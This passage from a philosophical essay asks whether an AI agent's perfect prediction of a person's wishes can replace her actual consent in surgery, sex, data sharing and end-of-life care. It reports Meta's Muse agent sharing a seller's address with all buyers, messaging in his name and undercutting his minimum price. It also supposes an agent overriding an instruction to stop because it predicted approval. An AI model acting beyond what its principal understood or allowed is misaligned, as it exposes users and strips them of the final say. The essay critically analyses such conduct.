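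One objection is that her hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification for treating her. If doctors may treat her because she would consent, and she would consent because she wants to live, then it seems that they may treat her simply because she wants to live. Enoch answers with an analogy from chemistry. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble, and a scientist may still explain why it dissolved by its solubility, because any of those structures would have had the same effect. Similarly, the patient might agree out of fear of death, out of obedience to doctors, or because she wants to finish a philosophy paper, and the doctors need to know only that she would agree, not why.

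That answer seems to suit a predictive model, which returns a yes or no without reasons. But Enoch then adds two unconscious patients who would refuse the blood if awake, one because of the fear of needles discussed earlier and the other because she is a Christian Scientist. He thinks doctors may treat the first, but that treating the second is at least more troubling, because overriding her faith would be an attack on her self.

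Enoch's argument therefore depends on V(*s*), the choice that fits a person's values, rather than A(*s*), her actual choice, which is a refusal for both patients. The two also differ in a case he finds difficult, in which a man devoted to Christian Science would weaken and accept the blood if he were conscious. Enoch isn't sure what doctors should do, and suspects that both the man's faith and his predicted yes matter to some degree.

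All these patients raise the concern for a person's deep commitments that Enoch calls non-alienation. His example of sovereignty is a family dinner at which his daughter withholds the salt for the sake of his health and he insists on having it. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but the salt on his dinner is his to decide about, even if he might have decided otherwise under better conditions. Enoch thinks sovereignty matters most in sex, where no hypothetical consent can overcome an actual refusal. It also matters in politics, since a dictator whose policies happened to match all his subjects' deepest values would still be a dictator.

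On this view, a hypothetical yes can replace an actual one when consent matters mainly because of non-alienation and the yes would come from the person's deep commitments. It can't when the purpose of asking is to give her the final say, though it may still make an act less wrong without making it right. The unconscious patient is a strong case for hypothetical consent because nobody can offer her the final say in time. The medical rule of substituted judgment, under which a surrogate decides as the patient would have, relies on a similar idea. Maria can be offered the final say, since she is awake and has a phone.

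A defender of delegation could reply that the salt case involves an actual refusal, while Maria has refused nothing. The agent does what she would have told it to do, so it is hard to see what it has taken from her. Enoch gives a useful case in a footnote, crediting it to Japa Pallikkathayil. A colleague would gladly lend you his book if you asked, but would resent your borrowing it without asking. His predicted yes is an answer to a request, and you haven't made one. He wants the lending of his books to depend on him.

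Enoch also mentions Dougherty's example of a stranger who gently taps a sleeping train passenger on the shoulder to wake him at the last stop. Nobody thinks the stranger needed permission in advance. Perhaps the passenger's hypothetical consent is only evidence that the tap does him some good and no harm. Step 1 may therefore fail for small intrusions, and much of what an agent does for Maria in an ordinary week is about as intrusive as that tap.

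### Having made a choice and having had one

The argument so far assumes that consent works by engaging a person's will. T. M. Scanlon calls this the will-based view. On this view, people have a basic moral power to make an outcome legitimate by voluntarily giving up a right, and no further moral principle explains that power.

Scanlon rejects the view that an outcome is legitimate only if the person actually chose it, because of cases like this one. A gym is closing and warns its members that it will give anything left in their lockers to charity after April 1. One member means to fetch his shoes and racquet but forgets. He never decided to give them up, but the gym may still dispose of them because he had a fair chance to collect them. Scanlon concludes that an outcome is legitimate because the person had the choice under good enough conditions, whether or not they made it. He thinks his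 view can also explain why some cases require a deliberate, explicit yes.

On the will-based view, the model's accuracy is irrelevant because Maria did not exercise her will when the agent released her records. On Scanlon's view, the agent has to give her a real opportunity to affect the result. Releasing the records without telling her doesn't do this, but telling her on Monday that they will go out on Friday unless she objects may be enough, even if she reads the message and then forgets about it. A notice like that is surely enough for the phone plan, but not for the operation, because people miss messages and the harm from missing that one would be too great.

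Scanlon thinks we insist on explicit consent in weighty matters, such as marriage or the transfer of a large fortune, because nothing less protects people well enough against very bad results that they don't want. A perfect agent would never produce a result that Maria would have refused, so on his account much of the reason for insisting on her explicit yes would disappear. Someone who holds the will-based view can't accept that conclusion. On both views, though, an ordinary, fallible agent should ask her.

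Some of the protection would still be useful. A consultation with a surgeon can change a patient's mind, so the agent would have to predict what Maria would say after the consultation, which may differ from what she would type in reply to a message. The surgeon also needs something to rely on, and he can't inspect the model to check that it is perfect. And Scanlon thinks people want to make some choices themselves for reasons other than getting the result they prefer, and a more accurate forecast may not satisfy those reasons.

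### Authorising the agent in advance

The best reply to the five-step argument accepts all of it and adds the missing actual consent. Maria gives this consent once, in advance, by authorising the agent to consent on her behalf. People already give one another this kind of authority. In Enoch's example, someone who agrees to arbitration gives the arbitrator a power to create duties for him. Estlund notes that nearly everyone accepts that consent can establish authority under the right conditions. If Maria has authorised the agent, the university that receives her records is no longer relying on a prediction alone.

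How good the reply is depends on what she has authorised. The table compares three arrangements for her medical records.

| | Messenger | Bounded mandate | Open mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maria's instruction | "Tell this university yes." | "Until December, say yes to diabetes studies at universities if I would." | "Say yes whenever I would." |
| What she knows at the time | The particular request | The kind of request | Only that the agent's answers will match hers |
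| What the agent settles | Nothing | Requests within her limits | Every request |
| Time between her yes and the act | Usually short | Months at most | Unlimited |

Under the bounded mandate, the agent accepts a request only if Maria would accept it if asked and it falls within the limits she has stated. The open mandate drops the second condition. A perfect agent, unlike a human attorney, can't accept a request she would refuse. But under the open mandate, Maria has agreed to every request she would accept without knowing what most of them are.

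Prior authorisation works only if Maria has actually given it. A perfect model could predict that she would sign an open mandate if someone offered her one, but she would still need to sign it, because the original argument against replacing a yes with a prediction applies here too.

### Surgery, sex and data

Doctors explain the risks of an operation before they ask for consent, so surgery is a good test of how much Maria has to know. An agent that acts only as her messenger passes easily, because Maria talks to the surgeon and makes up her mind before the agent returns the form.

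Surgeons also accept bounded mandates. The standard consent form in England's National Health Service allows further procedures during an operation only if they turn out to be necessary to save the patient's life or prevent serious harm to her health. Without such a mandate, a surgeon can be held liable even when he operates well. In *Mohr v. Williams*, decided in Minnesota in 1905, a woman had agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon found that her left ear was in worse condition and successfully operated on it instead. The state's supreme court held that he had needed her consent. A perfect model might have predicted that she would agree, but he could also have let her wake up and asked her.

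If Maria had signed an open mandate leaving decisions about surgery to the agent, she would have authorised something, but she could still object that she hadn't known her left ear was in question when she signed. Her not knowing wouldn't necessarily invalidate the mandate, because patients may choose not to know. Some tell their doctors that they don't want to hear about the risks, and many bioethicists accept this as long as the patient understands what she is declining to hear. An open mandate might therefore be valid if Maria understood how much she was leaving to the agent. It would be strange to want one for an operation she has time to discuss, but more sensible for emergencies.

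Sex is the hardest case for prior authorisation because a person may change her mind at any moment, and the other person must then stop. A yes that Maria gave in the morning doesn't oblige her to anything in the evening. At most it tells her partner what to expect. A bounded mandate is of almost no use here, because she can speak for herself if she is awake and can't withdraw consent if she isn't. In *R. v. J.A.* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada gave great weight to this inability to withdraw when it held that a person cannot consent in advance to sexual activity that takes place while she is unconscious.

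The strongest case for accepting a predicted yes comes from long relationships. Enoch allows that one partner may perhaps wake the other with a touch that would require actual consent between other people, because the sleeper would have agreed. A couple might also discuss such things beforehand. An agent with a perfect model could even report, second by second, whether the sleeper would want to stop. But this would only tell her partner what she would say. She still could not stop him herself, and consent to sex is mainly supposed to secure that power.

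Sharing data is in one respect worse, though it looks milder, because nobody can undo it. Maria can stop an operation by withdrawing her consent the day before, but if she withdraws her consent to a disclosure the day after, the recipient already has the information. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto makes the same point about AI agents in *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times. A user who connects a credit card can disconnect it later, but by then the agent has read the whole transaction history.

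Medical research uses open-ended consent to data sharing on a large scale. Biobanks store tissue and health records for studies that nobody has yet designed, so they can't describe those studies to donors. Many therefore ask for *broad consent*, which covers future research of a general kind, supervised by an ethics committee. UK Biobank recruited about 500,000 people between 2006 and 2010 on roughly these terms. Participants can withdraw their data from future use, but not from completed studies.

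Critics of broad consent say it isn't informed, since donors can't know what they are agreeing to. Its defenders answer that donors know how the biobank will choose among studies and can reasonably agree to that. The critics' concern has some basis. Starting in 1990, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to researchers at Arizona State University, believing it was for diabetes research. The consent form allowed broader research, and researchers also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancestral migrations, which some members found deeply offensive. The university settled with the tribe in 2010 for $700,000.

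A perfect predictive model would have prevented this by refusing the studies each donor objected to. For biobanks, an open mandate to a perfect agent is clearly better than the broad consent many people already accept, because the agent would apply each donor's own standard instead of a committee's single standard for half a million donors. Anyone who thinks broad consent is valid should also accept this arrangement, so long as donors can leave it. Anyone who rejects both must hold that consent requires knowing about the particular study, and would have to give up a good deal of existing research.

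Maria's mandate can't cover what her friends and family wrote to her, which an agent also reads when it reads her inbox. Veronica Rivera of Georgia Tech notes in the Los Angeles Times that they may never have agreed to an agent reading their messages. A perfect model of Maria can predict whether she would pass on her brother's messages about his divorce, and Maria can authorise the agent to do whatever she would do, but the agent still wouldn't have her brother's permission.

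### A mandate that Maria cannot take back

If Maria made her open mandate irrevocable, the agent would consent on her behalf for the rest of her life, and nothing she said would stop it.

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill considers the extreme case of a person who sells himself as a slave, and he agrees that such a contract should be void. We normally leave people's voluntary acts alone out of respect for their liberty, but someone who sells himself gives up all future use of that liberty in a single act. Mill thinks the principle of freedom can't require that a person be free not to be free. He adds that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any engagement that isn't about money.

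Some theorists hold that consent is void only when it fails to express what the person really wants. Estlund calls this the hardline view and observes that it would allow people to become slaves if they truly wanted to. Many people reject the view for that reason, so they must accept that some consent is void even though it accurately expresses the person's will. An irrevocable mandate could be void in this way, even if Maria had wanted it.

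Maria's position would differ from a slave's, because a master imposes his own will and the agent would do only what she would have chosen. Mill says that a person's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least bearable, and a perfect prediction is equally good evidence. If that were Mill's only reason for respecting choice, he would have no objection to the agent. But he objects to the slave contract because it gives up liberty itself, and Maria would have given that up too. Her refusal would never again be final, even if the agent always agreed with it.

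The objection disappears if she can revoke the agent's mandate. She might then want to stop the agent even though she would approve each of its next actions, just as the colleague wants people to ask for his books even though he would say yes. If the agent ignored her instruction to stop because it had predicted her approval, it would be overruling her.

### Matt Robb and the "always allow" button

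In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto video maker who reviews consumer technology, let Meta's personal agent, Muse, handle some of his sales on Facebook Marketplace. NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* reconstructs one of them, the sale of a keyboard he had listed at CA$15, from screenshots he posted. Muse arranged a pickup with a buyer, who said he would come between 8 and 10 in the evening. The buyer reached the building at about 9:15 and waited. At 9:27 Robb's account sent him an automatic message, "Yep I'm here!", but Robb wasn't there. The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating.

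Robb first said that Muse had given out his address without permission, but later found that he had given it permission. According to Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, the agent had drafted a template for the listing that included his pickup address. Robb chose "allow always" instead of "allow one time", and Muse then sent the message to everyone who made an offer. He had thought it would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer. This explanation comes from Robb and Meta, and nobody outside Meta appears to have examined the agent's records.

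Robb thought Muse would do little more than pass on messages, but the setting gave it much broader authority. That permission does poorly on every test. Robb did not know what it covered, and it did not distinguish between buyers. He could withdraw the permission, but he could not take back his address from people who already had it. Muse told him about the pickup only after the buyer had come.

On the will-based view, Robb did not consent to the disclosure, because he did not know he was permitting it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* argues that the person who gives consent and the person who receives it must share an understanding of what has changed between them, which leads to the same result. Scanlon, by contrast, holds that a person can give up a right without realising it if he should reasonably have understood what he was doing. On his view, whether Robb did so depends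 on how clearly the screen explained "always" and on how much was at stake.

A home address is a lot to risk on one button, and Robb tests such products regularly. Jason Aten, a technology columnist at *Inc.*, was similarly surprised to find that Muse had copied his text messages, although he was sure he had refused it access. A Meta executive replied that the feature works only for users who turn it on. Aten answered, Engadget reports, that even if he had clicked something without realising it, a company should not design a system that surprises people like this. Two cases don't show how often users misread the setting, but Scanlon's test depends on whether people had a fair chance to understand it, and two experienced reviewers apparently did not.

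Muse was also far from a perfect model. For another item, it apparently suggested that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set, an error Meta acknowledged to the Associated Press. He has since told the agent to check with him before it agrees to any pickup, which limits the open permission he had given it.

A perfect model of Robb would have refused any deal he would have refused, so he would have had no complaint about the price. But suppose he would have been happy to sell the keyboard to this buyer that evening. The agent would have predicted his yes correctly, and the buyer would still have stood outside for 23 minutes, because Robb did not know anyone was coming. A person who agrees to a pickup knows about it because he was asked, whereas an agent that predicts his answer has to tell him separately. If it is going to message him before the buyer sets out, it could ask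 him in the same message.

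## Predicting what an incapacitated patient would choose

Robb's agent could have asked him about the pickup, but doctors often treat patients they cannot ask. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) reports that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when key treatment decisions come up. Bioethicists have therefore argued in great detail about whether a prediction can substitute for a choice.

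*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married 26-year-old woman whose heart stops early one morning. She survives with a severe brain injury. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state, shows no sign of awareness, and receives food and water through a tube. Her doctors ask her family whether to continue. S has not written an advance directive, and her family is sharply divided over what she would choose.

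### Substituted judgment and the people who exercise it

The usual rule in such cases is substituted judgment, which means that the surrogate, here probably S's husband, should decide as S would have if she could. If she had left instructions, he would follow them. Without them, he has to work from her values and earlier choices. He should use her best interests as the standard only if nobody knows anything about her values, and then choose what a reasonable person would want in her condition.

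The definition of C(*s*) needs a small change here, because S could not answer if anyone asked her. We have to ask what she would choose in a different situation, *s*′, in which she understands her condition and can reply, and there is more than one such situation. The day before her collapse, S might have refused tube feeding at once, while someone who has lived with a serious disability for a year may accept treatment she had always expected to refuse. Earp and colleagues look for the choice that fits the values the patient held when she was last able to decide.

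In 2006 David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies in which patients and their surrogates separately answered questions about hypothetical illnesses. The surrogates' answers matched the patients' 68% of the time. Surrogates were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them. Funer and Hempeler describe this as getting about a third of cases wrong, and Earp and colleagues describe it as only slightly better than chance, which would be 50% on a yes-or-no question.

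Some of these mismatches may occur even when proxies know what the patient wanted. *Free-Text Responses in a Nationally Representative Experimental Survey about End-of-Life Care Choices* reports on survey participants who acted as proxies. The survey told them what the person had wanted, but they often chose according to how advanced the dementia was, how good they thought the person's life was, or their own experience. An accurate forecast of the person's wishes wouldn't change a decision made on those grounds.

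### Two designs for a predictor

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical program, the Patient Preference Predictor, to help surrogates. It would compare the patient with thousands of people who had answered a survey about their lives and the treatment they would want. *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence* (Sharadin 2018) gives a simplified example. Suppose a hospital knows only that its patient is 34, male, unmarried and a college graduate, and that 90% of such men prefer the first of two treatments, 8% prefer the second and 2% don't mind. The program would report, with 90% confidence, that he prefers the first.

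Critics complained that this reflects other people more than the patient. Earp and colleagues responded with a personalised version, built by fine-tuning a language model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised body of text, which here would come mostly from the patient. The personalised version might predict that S would want tube feeding to continue even if most women her age would not.

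| | Population-based predictor | Personalised predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A large survey, plus the patient's age, sex, education, religion and similar facts | The patient's emails, posts, health records, questionnaire answers and choices in specially designed games; relatives' answers if needed |
| Output | The probability that she prefers each treatment | Her likely treatment choice, how she would want others to decide for her, and how sure she would be |
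| Intended role | An aid to discussion, a default the surrogate can reject, or a default that yields only to compelling reasons | An extra source of information for surrogates and doctors, who keep the decision |

In 2025, Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues published a prototype in *NEJM AI* that uses machine learning to predict an individual's preferences, though it is not the fine-tuned language model that Earp and colleagues have in mind. The researchers asked people who could still decide for themselves about hypothetical treatments and compared their answers with the prototype's predictions. Earp and colleagues report that its mean accuracy was 70.6% (standard deviation 1.3 points), which its developers describe as on a par with or better than typical estimates of human surrogates' accuracy.

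That is encouraging but modest. It is less than three points above the 68% in the 2006 review, and that figure comes from different patients and different questions, so we don't yet know whether the prototype would be more accurate than S's husband. Matching relatives is also a low standard. In 2000, William Smucker and colleagues found that assuming the most common preference predicted elderly patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment as well as the patients' chosen surrogates did.

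Better tests will be hard to design. If doctors withdraw treatment and the patient dies, she can't say whether they were right. If she recovers, her illness may have changed what she wants. Earp and colleagues suggest studying people shortly before they lose capacity, and again afterwards if they regain it, but they accept that some uncertainty will remain however doctors decide.

### Statistics about a patient and her own reasons

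Several critics would object to a predictor even if it never made a mistake. Sharadin's essay draws on a puzzle from the law of evidence. A blue bus hits a woman's car, and one company runs 99% of the blue buses in her city. Most American courts would not hold the company liable on that figure alone. Sharadin notes that even 999 buses in 1,000 would not satisfy legal scholars, who want evidence about the particular bus. It may be wrong in the same way to decide an incapacitated woman's treatment by what women like her prefer, as if belonging to a group determined her preferences.

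Sharadin concludes only that anyone who worries about the bus should also worry about the predictor, and he suspects that both worries are mistaken. He imagines a guest who brings wine to dinner because his host listens to public radio, whose listeners tend to prefer wine to ale. The host may feel slighted when he explains this, but he has only used a clue to find out what she likes, and he hasn't denied that her taste is her own.

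The objection looks weaker still against a perfect model. The 99% troubles people because this case might be the exception, but a perfect model would be right about the exceptions too. Similarly, if one company ran every blue bus in the city, its share of the buses would be enough to show that the bus was one of its own.

The philosopher Stephen John argues that people who decide for an incapacitated patient should rely only on considerations that the patient would accept as reasons. Even an accurate predictor could break this rule. For example, an elderly woman who has been an observant Catholic all her life may regard her faith, but not her age, as a reason to choose one treatment over another. A predictor that used both would rely on a fact that she would have ignored.

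Defenders of the population-based predictor answer that it treats the patient's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for wanting it. In their test case, an unconscious woman disliked her birthplace and didn't want anyone to take it into account. The predictor will match her preference 75% of the time if her surrogate enters the birthplace and 55% if he leaves it out. They think the more accurate prediction does more for her autonomy, because the treatment becomes part of her life, unlike the surrogate's grounds for choosing it. They agree that her wish about the birthplace has some weight, but deny that the weight comes from autonomy.

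This is plausible as long as she is unconscious. If she were awake and told her doctors how to decide for her, they could hardly say that her instruction had nothing to do with autonomy.

In 2024, before the prototype appeared, Starke and Jox made a broader objection in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots*. They argue that even if engineers solved every technical problem, respecting a patient would require someone to understand and apply the reasoning behind her preferences, and people gain that understanding by knowing her and her history. Someone could choose the right treatment by chance without respecting her at all. Starke and Jox add that only another autonomous agent, with consciousness and free will, can fully respect a person's autonomy.

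The point about chance is a good objection to tossing a coin, but a perfect model would be right about S in every situation, so it would not be right by luck. The claim about autonomous agents is hard to assess, but it may be mistaken about who needs to show respect. Nobody expects a computer to respect S when a doctor uses it to check her blood group. Similarly, a doctor who follows a forecast because he cares what S wanted is respecting her himself.

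Earp and colleagues also doubt that the reasoning matters so much. Suppose a family knows that their grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma if he had less than a 25% chance of recovering fully. Knowing this helps them respect his wishes, even if they don't know why he chose that threshold. Relatives often predict a patient's choice incorrectly, which suggests that they often don't know the patient's reasons either. A language model could at least suggest reasons for people to assess. For example, it might cite an old email about a friend's father who could not communicate after a stroke, in which the patient said he would never want to be kept alive like that.

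The reason a language model gives for a prediction may not be what produced it, so the family would have to judge the email for themselves. Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that if such an email exists, the family can read it in context and doesn't need the model, and that if nothing of the kind exists, the model will at best fall back on what people in general prefer, while sounding as if it knew the patient. The first objection underrates how hard it is to find one message among thirty years of correspondence, and the second could not apply to a perfect model. The second is a serious concern for existing models, though, because the twins in the Columbia studies resembled the generic model more than the people they were meant to represent.

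Starke and Jox also predict that once a program has proved more accurate than relatives, relatives will no longer feel able to go against it, so the program will in effect decide. Earp and colleagues want surrogates and doctors to remain responsible, and would let families choose not to see the prediction. They see some good in disagreement, because a husband who rejects the prediction might have to ask whether he is thinking of his wife's wishes or his own needs. If the model were perfect, he could no longer claim to know her better, and would have to argue that something other than her predicted choice should count.

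### The right treatment without a decision

Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, thinks that people on both sides of the debate have misdescribed what a predictor could achieve. He grants in a companion piece, *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, that such tools might predict a patient's preferences better than relatives do. But he argues that giving a patient the treatment she prefers is not the same as respecting her autonomy. He would instead justify predictors on the grounds that they could honour her unique identity and spare her family some distress.

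His argument depends on a comparison with patients who can still decide. If acting on a person's values is enough to respect her autonomy when she is unconscious, it seems that it should also be enough when she is awake. A doctor could then give her a placebo without telling her, on the reasonable assumption that she would prefer it, and claim to have respected her autonomy.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that the second step doesn't follow. A competent patient's current choices have clear priority, and deceiving her undermines them however well the placebo suits her values. When a patient can't choose, her earlier values are the best guide left. They add that if respect for autonomy always required explicit and specific consent, emergency treatment of unconscious patients, broad consent to research and even repeat prescriptions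 would violate autonomy.

Enoch's distinction between sovereignty and non-alienation helps explain why both sides have a point. The placebo may fit the patient's deep commitments, but it takes the final say away from her. S has no final say to lose, so acting in line with her commitments is the most anyone can do for her. In her case, it makes little practical difference whether doctors call this respecting her former autonomy, as Earp and colleagues do, or honouring her identity, as Annoni prefers. The choice matters much more for a patient who is awake, because a doctor who thinks a correct guess already respects her autonomy may see no need to ask her.

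The same distinction applies to advance directives. Sharadin imagines a hospital policy, which he stresses nobody recommends. You have refused extensive palliative care in your directive, but the ethics board provides it anyway, because 99.94% of people like you want it and you may have been wrong about your own preferences when you wrote it. If people misjudge their own wishes often enough, the policy makes you more likely to get what you want. Sharadin, at least in some moods, feels that you still have a complaint, but he finds it hard to say what it is. He thinks it would be odd to insist on a directive merely because you had written it.

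Funer and Hempeler quote Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued long before anyone proposed a predictor that it is a mistake to treat an advance directive only as evidence of what someone would choose. Writing a directive is also an act, much like giving consent. A board that treats a patient's refusal only as evidence of her preferences overlooks the fact that she made a decision.

It is less clear how long such a decision should bind others. Suppose that S had signed a refusal of tube feeding at 18, and that a perfect model showed she would now accept tube feeding. Many people would want to follow the model. Those who would follow the directive would have to argue that S had exercised authority over her own treatment by signing it, and explain why that authority should outlast her wish to refuse.

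Only about one in three American adults has completed an advance directive of any kind. Funer and Hempeler would like developers to put at least as much effort into helping people plan their care as into predicting what they would have chosen. Tan, Ding and Tang (2025), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence in Advance Care Planning*, reviewed 42 studies and found that researchers had mainly used AI to detect planning conversations and records of them. Earp and colleagues are less hopeful about planning, citing a review by Sean Morrison and colleagues that found no evidence that planning influences medical decisions at the end of life. That is a good reason to develop predictors as well, but it doesn't make a prediction equivalent to the patient's own decision.

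### Patients who would rather leave it to someone

Some patients may have had no preference for a model to predict. S may never have thought about tube feeding. She might have formed a view only when asked, and her answer could have depended on how the question was worded. Other patients' preferences change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review by Catherine Auriemma and colleagues in which most patients' wishes about end-of-life care stayed stable, but about 30% of patients changed theirs in ways that were hard to foresee.

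A patient with no view about treatment may still have a clear view about who should decide. Um argues in *Autonomy, shared agency and prediction* that following the decision of a surrogate the patient has chosen is itself a way of respecting her autonomy, and one that a predictor can't provide. If she chooses her sister, she entrusts the decision to someone she expects to handle it with care. She may not be looking for the most accurate guesser. If she had wanted only accuracy, she would have reason to complain each time her sister guessed wrong, and many people would not think they had such a reason.

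Defenders of predictors reply that most people want their families involved because they believe their families know what they want. The survey evidence partly supports them. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which Wendler and colleagues asked 1,169 people whether they would want a predictor to help if a car accident left them unable to decide. 78.9% said yes and 15.2% said no. But most of those in favour, 54% of the whole sample, wanted their families to receive the prediction and decide what to do with it. Another 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and only 7% wanted doctors to follow it even if the family objected.

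Respondents might have trusted a perfect predictor more. Still, roughly a fifth of people appear to give priority to their family's involvement even when the family doesn't know which treatment they would prefer, and a more accurate prediction would not address that priority.

The personalised predictor is meant to cover such wishes too, since its output includes how the patient would want others to decide. A perfect version might predict that S would have wanted her sister to make the decision. Anyone who trusts the program should then let the sister decide, even if she chooses a treatment that S would have refused. But S never asked her sister to do this, so the sister would have the role without the act of entrusting that matters to Um.

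### When the patient can still answer

Suppose instead that Maria is awake and talking to a surgeon about her operation, and her agent has a perfect model of her. The model predicts that she will agree, just as a perfect model might have predicted that S would accept tube feeding. The arguments for relying on the prediction are much weaker for Maria than for S.

Someone else has to decide for S. Her husband or parents can guess what she would choose, or the doctors can do what they think best. A forecast that is right more often than any of them is an improvement, and it takes nothing from S that the others would have left her. For Maria, the alternative to the forecast is to ask her. The 2006 review and the test of the prototype both measured accuracy against the patient's own answer, so even a perfect model can only match what Maria would say if asked.

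Defenders of the population-based predictor rely on this difference. They say the predictor can't take away a patient's control over her life, because doctors would use it only for patients who have already lost that control. Maria hasn't lost it. If her agent answered the surgeon without consulting her, the forecast would replace a choice she could have made, rather than substitute for one she couldn't make, as it does for S.

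So the medical proposals give only limited support to people who want personal agents to decide for their principals. Earp and colleagues argue that inferring someone's values can be a way of respecting her when she can no longer choose, and they explicitly reject using the inference to override people who still can. But they mostly assert that a competent patient's choice has priority and say little about why, since Annoni and their other critics agree that it does. Someone who thinks only the result matters could accept everything they say about S and still ask what Maria gains from a frightening conversation that will end in the same operation.

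One answer is that Maria can choose to avoid the conversation, without the agent deciding to skip it. Many patients tell their surgeon to do whatever he thinks best. If she told her agent the same, she would be entrusting the decision to it, which is closer to choosing a sister as surrogate than to having a program guess for her. Um's argument against using predictors for unconscious patients may therefore strengthen the case for delegation by conscious ones. This leaves open whether a program can be entrusted with a decision the way a sister can.

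The model could also help a patient decide for herself. Funer and Hempeler describe a proposed tool that would show her what share of people like her want doctors to attempt resuscitation at a given chance of survival. She could start from that figure and then disagree with it. A personalised forecast could serve the same purpose, and might be more useful when it surprised her, because she would have to work out whether something was missing from the model or from her own reasoning.

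Some cases fall between S's and Maria's. Maria will be unconscious for only a few hours during her operation, and most decisions can wait that long, as the one in *Mohr v. Williams* could have. If a decision can't wait, the forecast is again a substitute, even outside medicine. Suppose Maria's landlord emails while she is under anaesthetic, offering to renew her lease if she accepts by five o'clock. The agent knows that she would accept, nobody can ask her, and she will lose her home if it does nothing. Renewing the lease then looks much like giving blood to an unconscious patient who would want it. If the offer had come three days earlier, the agent could have asked her, so it would have had no excuse for accepting without doing so.

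## Authorship: whether a predicted choice is the person's own

If Maria's agent renews her lease while she is under anaesthetic, she keeps the home she wanted, and she may have authorised the agent to sign for her. But she was unconscious, so she did not decide to renew the lease then. Some philosophers would say that such a choice is not really hers, even if she permitted it and would have made the same one.

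A person is the author of a choice if she made it by her own judgment; it isn't enough that the choice matches what she would have chosen. Authorship differs from valid consent, and a person can have either without the other. Someone who agrees to arbitration consents in advance to the ruling but isn't its author. Someone who hands her wallet to an armed robber makes that decision herself, although her consent is invalid.

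Authorship also differs from accuracy. If a stranger at the next table orders the same soup as Maria, neither woman has made the other's choice. A perfect agent would always order what Maria would have chosen, and not by coincidence, but that alone doesn't make Maria the one who ordered.

### Making up one's mind and finding out about it

In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran distinguishes two ways to answer a question about one's own mind. If a friend asks Maria whether she believes it will rain, she normally looks at the sky and thinks about the weather rather than about herself. Moran calls her answer an avowal, because it commits her to a view of the weather. She could also infer from her own behaviour, such as having packed an umbrella, that she must expect rain. This is attribution, which anyone watching her could do equally well.

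A person can report a feeling without being able to avow it. Moran describes a woman in psychoanalysis who becomes convinced, from her analyst's interpretations and her own conduct, that she feels betrayed by someone close to her. Yet when she considers what he did, she can't conclude that he betrayed her.

Moran then imagines someone who knows all her own attitudes instantly and without error, by a sort of telepathy aimed at herself. In effect, she has a perfect predictive model of herself. He thinks she would still lack something, because she would have no more say over her attitudes than over a stranger's.

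Lucy O'Brien points out that a person's "authority" over their own mind can mean that they know best what is in it, or that what is in it is up to them. A perfect model could know someone's mind better than they do, but it wouldn't follow that what they think or do is up to the model.

Moran makes a similar point with a coin toss. A woman who can't decide about a job resolves to take it if the coin lands heads. It does, and she wonders whether to toss again to make sure. A second toss is pointless if she is committed to the first result, and if she isn't, she should think about what makes her hesitate. Maria would make the same mistake if her agent forecast that she would take the charity job and she kept asking it whether she really wanted it.

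In *Replies to Heal, Reginster, Wilson, and Lear*, Moran recounts that two critics asked what is wrong with viewing oneself as a spectator would. Sometimes nothing is wrong with it. A man who has given up smoking five times would be wise to consult his record before promising to quit again, and Moran accepts that such detachment has its uses. Other critics complain that Moran makes the mind too deliberate. Maria picks up her usual coffee without weighing anything, and it would be odd to deny that she chose it. Authorship therefore doesn't require reflection, only that the person's own judgment was at work, as Maria's is when she notices the queue and walks on.

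Christine Korsgaard makes the bolder claim in *Self-Constitution* (2009) that people make themselves into agents by choosing. A person has many conflicting impulses, and what she does counts as her action, rather than the effect of one impulse, only if she acts on a principle she accepts as her own. By doing so she unifies herself and gives content to what Korsgaard calls her practical identities, the roles under which she values her life, such as being someone's sister.

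Korsgaard argues that a person can constitute herself by choosing without already existing beforehand. Living things in general are like this, since an animal keeps itself in existence by its own activity, and nobody thinks it has to exist before it starts living. This is reasonable, but her view doesn't settle which decisions Maria must keep. A monk under a vow of obedience remains a person even though his abbot settles most of his day. Korsgaard could say that the monk chooses again each morning to obey. If so, Maria could delegate a great deal and still constitute herself by the choices she keeps, and no particular decision would have to be among them.

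### The argument and three replies

The argument from authorship runs as follows:

1. Maria is the author of a decision only if she settles for herself what to do.
2. Predicting how she would settle a question is not the same as her settling it.
3. When the agent predicts and acts, it relies on a prediction, and Maria settles nothing.
4. So she is not the author of the decision, however accurate the prediction is.
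5. Some decisions have their value, or do their work, only if she is their author.
6. So if the agent makes those decisions, they lose that value or fail to do that work.

A defender of delegation could use Harry Frankfurt's theory of the will to deny step 1. In a 1971 article, Frankfurt compared a drug addict who hates his craving and wishes it would not move him to act with one who is glad of his craving and would want to keep it. He thought the willing addict's desire is his own in a way the unwilling addict's is not. On this view, a desire is a person's own if he endorses it, wherever it came from. The defender can say the same about choices. If Maria wholeheartedly endorses the job her agent accepted, the choice is hers.

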